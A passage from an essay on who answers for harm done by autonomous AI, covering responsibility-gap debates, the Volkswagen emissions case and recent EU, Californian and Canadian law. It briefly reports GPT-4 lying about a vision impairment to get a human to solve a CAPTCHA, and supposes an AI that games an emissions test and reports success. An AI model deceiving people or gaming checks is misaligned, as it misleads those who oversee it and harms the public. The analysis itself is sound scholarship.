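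In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) defend a general version of this reply. They compare the maker to someone who does harm while drunk. The drunk person may have had no control at the time, but could have stopped drinking earlier, and so can be blamed indirectly. They define a responsibility gap as a case in which an artificial agent has done something for which blame is fitting, but no human being can be blamed, and they deny that such cases exist. In their view, either someone had earlier control and is indirectly to blame, or nobody did anything wrong and the harm was an accident.

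Matthias's own example of an accident helps their case. A technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, when the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost. He then supposes that the vehicle steers itself, using what it has learned about the terrain, and falls into a hole again. If nobody was careless either time, it is hard to see why only the second loss leaves a responsibility gap. The machine's "decision" could make the difference only if it were the kind of decision that deserves blame, but then the machine would be responsible and there would be no gap.

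Some harms occur even when every release is careful. Matthias describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. If a false alarm leads a healthy woman to believe for a month that she is dying, she has a real complaint, even though the designers seem to have chosen well.

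In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) argues that a person can owe something for a harm even if she does not deserve blame. He draws on Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be appalling for the driver to call it bad luck and walk away. Kiener holds that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. Answering may mean explaining what precautions she took, or only acknowledging her part and apologising.

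Kiener argues that AI leaves too many people answerable for harm rather than too few. He imagines Carol, who wrote software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, and Dan, who fitted tyres that use less fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the sensors mistake a brief gap in the fog for a clear road, and the car accelerates and skids. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan are both answerable, and perhaps the testers, the regulators and the people who designed the warning lights are too. Kiener admits that this is a problem, because victims cannot in practice question everyone, and picking a few people would be arbitrary.

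His account also uses a somewhat different sense of responsibility from Matthias's, which includes blame and legal liability. An apology from Carol supplies neither. Kiener replies that if people had a fair system for demanding answers, defenders of the gap would have to explain why anyone also needs blame when the answers reveal no fault. That seems right for the cancer program, but it would be less satisfying if the harm were great and the people who profited only had to apologize.

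Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, even argues that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome. Others want to replace the concept. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) divides it into epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments, while Veluwenkamp and Hindriks prefer the term "control gaps", in which an agent has less control than morality requires. Such an agent exposes people to risk before harming anyone. This directs attention to prevention, for example through safety engineering or human oversight, and makes finding someone to blame less urgent.

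### The start button

Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, tries to close the gap with a shorter argument. He imagines a fully automatic car factory that does nothing until a person presses a button. It usually builds the car in the blueprint, but one day a part is missing and the robots make a substitute out of other parts. The finished car works but differs from the design, and nobody specified or foresaw the substitute. Calderonio denies that the robots acted, because they carried out a program that allowed for adaptation and would have done nothing if nobody had pressed the button.

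Calderonio applies this to a test of GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The model needed a human worker to solve an online puzzle meant to keep out robots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. Nobody had ordered it to lie, though Calderonio points out that researchers had nudged it at two stages. In his view, the lie was part of executing an input, and the people who supplied the input remain responsible.

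To the objection that people respond to triggers too, Calderonio answers that someone can stay in bed when the alarm clock goes off, whereas the factory cannot refuse when someone presses its button. He also argues, plausibly, that if a program refused instructions at random, the refusal would express the programmer's will and not the program's. On emergent behaviour, he compares machines with children. He says that parents stop being responsible for a child who grows up and makes her own decisions, but an AI system, however capable, always needs activation and input.

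The argument is stronger on responsibility than on agency. A commander who switches on an autonomous weapon knows that it will select targets without her and may select the wrong ones. If it kills the wrong person, she can't excuse herself by saying she didn't pick him. According to Calderonio, she exercised control when she decided to switch the weapon on.

But something can be an agent even if someone else has to start it. During some heart operations, a surgeon stops the patient's heart and later restarts it. The patient could do nothing afterwards without that help, but if he robs a bank the following year, he does it himself and the surgeon is not to blame. Calderonio would say that the patient, unlike the factory, can refuse what others ask of him. That may be the right distinction, but it does not depend on whether someone else has to press the button.

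Responsibility is harder to assign when a system runs for a long time. Suppose an engineer at a water company switches on a program that learns to control the pumps, and then retires. Five years later, after much more learning, the program floods a street. The engineer started it, but her successors could have switched it off on any day since, and they had five years of evidence about how it behaved. They seem more responsible than she is, because being able to stop a system gives people continuing control over it. The start button in Calderonio's own factory gives no such control. Once the factory is running, it cannot stop until it finishes the car or fails, so the person who pressed the button controlled only whether the process began.

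Calderonio is inclined to hold a person responsible for effects that appear months or years later, but he admits that this responsibility does not fit the usual categories of intent, fault and causation.

He does not discuss systems that start other systems. If a program launches two copies of itself and each copy does the same, the tenth round of launches produces 1,024 new programs. The first launch still matters in the sense that none of them would exist without it. But a great-grandmother is also a necessary condition of everything her descendants do, and she could have known less about what each later generation would do. The same is true of the person who launched the first program, unless that person knew it would multiply.

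The chain may also have several starting points. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that when AI agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility is spread across owners, users and designers and is hard to attribute clearly. In one of its cases, the request came from someone who did not own the agent. People started each program in the 2010 crash separately, and nobody deliberately started the crash itself. People also started the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but that does not settle what those people should have foreseen.

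Serious crimes usually require intent or something close to it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent could therefore commit a crime for which no one is responsible, because the agent has no legal personality and its developer could not predict what it did. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers agents with no human operator and suggests finding ways to hold accountable the AI itself or an entity associated with it, such as an owner if there is one. If the AI had a bank account, a court could seize the money in it.

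The person who pressed the start button, then, made a choice. How much she should answer for depends on what she could have known at the time and on who could have intervened later.

### The Volkswagen software

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests. The software switched on equipment that reduced emissions during a test and switched it off in ordinary driving, when emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit. *AI, agency and responsibility* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2018) uses the case to separate what software contributes to a wrong from what people contribute.

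They divide the work between three parties. The *users* are Volkswagen's top management, not the drivers. Management commissioned the work and wanted a car that performed well and passed the test. The *designers* were the engineers, who allegedly realised that the engines could not meet both goals without further investment, did not want to tell their superiors, and wrote the cheating software. The *artifact* was the software, which detected the test and adjusted the engine thousands of times with no engineer present. This kind of fraud required all three.

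Johnson and Verdicchio say that the software had causal agency, since it affected what happened, but that only the people had intentional agency, the capacity to act on intentions. They call the combined agency of the managers, engineers and software triadic agency. Their view resembles Verbeek's, in which agency is spread over people and things, but they separate agency from responsibility and assign responsibility to people alone. Management said that the engineers had acted without its knowledge, but it set the goals and may have created a company in which engineers were afraid to report failure.

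The engineers specified, foresaw and intended the cheating, in the terms used for the two-rule robot. It was unintended only relative to managers who did not know about it, if there were any. So the real case involves no emergence, and Johnson and Verdicchio add an imaginary one that does. In their version, Volkswagen replaces its engineers with an advanced AI and tells it to make the car pass the test without raising the price. The AI reports success, and regulators later discover that it invented the same trick.

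In this case, the designer is a machine. Johnson and Verdicchio hold that it has only causal agency, so it can be neither malicious nor negligent. They then look to the people who commissioned the AI and those who built it. An investigator can ask whether either group considered that it might find an illegal solution. The managers may be at fault if they asked for a system that would solve problems regardless of the law, as may the builders if they never asked whether it would have to obey the law. However many machines are involved, the investigator keeps tracing back until she reaches people who set a goal without adequate limits.

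This is a sensible way to investigate, and the experiments on learning systems support it. A manager who asks only for a pass mark has set a careless scoring rule, much as Layzell did when he rewarded a strong signal and got circuits that acted as radios. Engineers now know that machines exploit such rules, so it is increasingly hard to claim that nobody could have expected the result.

Their reason for denying that the AI has intentions is less secure. They say that AI is computational and intentions are not, but concede that they have no decisive evidence against the view that a computation could amount to a mental state. They also have a second argument for human responsibility. They treat responsibility as a way of motivating people to behave well, so it should fall on those who can make accidents less likely. Blaming the software would not make managers more careful. This is true even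 if the software has intentions, although there would be reason to reconsider if a machine changed its conduct because it expected blame.

### What the law says about surprise

A court can sometimes order compensation without finding anyone blameworthy, by asking who should bear the loss. Lawmakers have begun to decide who should bear losses caused by machines whose behaviour nobody designed.

The traditional difficulty is that negligence law generally holds a defendant liable only for kinds of harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), Ryan Calo argues that this foreseeability requirement is hard to reconcile with robots that behave in useful ways nobody planned, which he prefers to call "emergent" rather than "autonomous". He expects some systems to surprise everyone involved, particularly when they interact, and thinks courts may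 need another test. In a later column, *Is the Law Ready for Driverless Cars?* (2018), he imagines a hybrid car that learns to save fuel by starting each day with a full battery, so it runs its petrol engine overnight in the garage and the fumes kill the family.

The example may not defeat the existing rule, because courts often ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh had left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy of eight knocked one in, and an explosion that nobody could have expected burned him badly. The House of Lords held that he could recover damages because burns from a lamp were foreseeable. Carmakers likewise know that an engine running in a closed garage can poison people. Calo's point holds better for new kinds of harm, and for accidents among many machines, where each maker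 may have foreseen only its own machine's behaviour.

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, includes something like emergence in its definition of an AI system. Article 3 describes a machine-based system that works with "varying levels of autonomy", "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and infers from its input how to generate outputs. Because of the word "may", a system with fixed weights can still qualify. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, describe autonomy as some independence from human involvement, which is the engineering sense of the word rather than the philosophical one. The Act places its duties on providers, deployers and others who supply or use the system, not on the system itself.

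The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, addresses unexpected behaviour more directly. It applies to products that enter the market or service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. As of October 2026, the 1985 directive still applies. Under both, an injured person must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The new directive expressly counts software as a product. When judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release. Recital 32 adds that a manufacturer who designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm.

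That is nearly the reply to Matthias in legal form, because choosing to release an unpredictable product makes the manufacturer liable. But a recital only guides how the articles are read and creates no separate rule. The claimant must still show a defect, though a court can presume one in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Manufacturers can also escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless a member state has removed that defence. The test is what anyone could have known, so the defence does not protect a designer who simply failed to run a simulation. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. It would therefore help a child knocked over by a learning robot dog (another of Matthias's examples) if the dog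 was defective, but not the executive on the 34th floor, whose loss was only financial.

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused it autonomously. Other defences remain available, including evidence about causation or foreseeability and the argument that someone else was partly at fault. Calo's problem therefore remains, because a developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

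Air Canada had tried something like the first excuse in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date his ticket was issued. Another page said the airline did not grant the fare after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay him a refund. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

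The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. He found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case does not show whether the mistake was emergent or something an employee had typed in, and Rivers's reasoning did not depend on which it was.

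### Liability without a ruling on agency

Nothing in these texts rules out a machine pursuing goals. California's law forbids using the claim that an AI caused harm autonomously as a defence, and it would have little purpose if nobody could plausibly make that claim. The AI Act's definition mentions a system's "explicit or implicit objectives". *Moffatt* comes closest to a denial, but Rivers rejected the idea that a chatbot is a separate *legal* entity, and a dog can pursue goals without being one.

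Under older rules, one party can be liable for what another agent does. An employer often has to pay for wrongs that an employee commits at work, but this does not imply that the employee is a tool. The French Civil Code makes the owner of an animal liable for the damage it causes, even if it had strayed or escaped. The animal may have been pursuing its own goal, beyond anyone's control and against its owner's wishes. The new rules treat machines in much the same way. They make machine agency irrelevant to whether a company can escape liability, and they do not settle whether machines are agents.

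The comparison with employees is imperfect because a victim can usually sue the employee as well. A machine owns nothing and cannot be a defendant, so if its maker is bankrupt or impossible to find, the victim may get no compensation. Lawmakers could address this by requiring insurance for machines, as many countries do for cars, without deciding whether machines are agents.

Agency might still matter as evidence, since knowing a machine's goal helps people foresee the harmful shortcuts it may try. If a lawyer had persuaded a court that the software really was trying to pass the emissions test, the manufacturer would have found it harder to claim that the cheating was unforeseeable.
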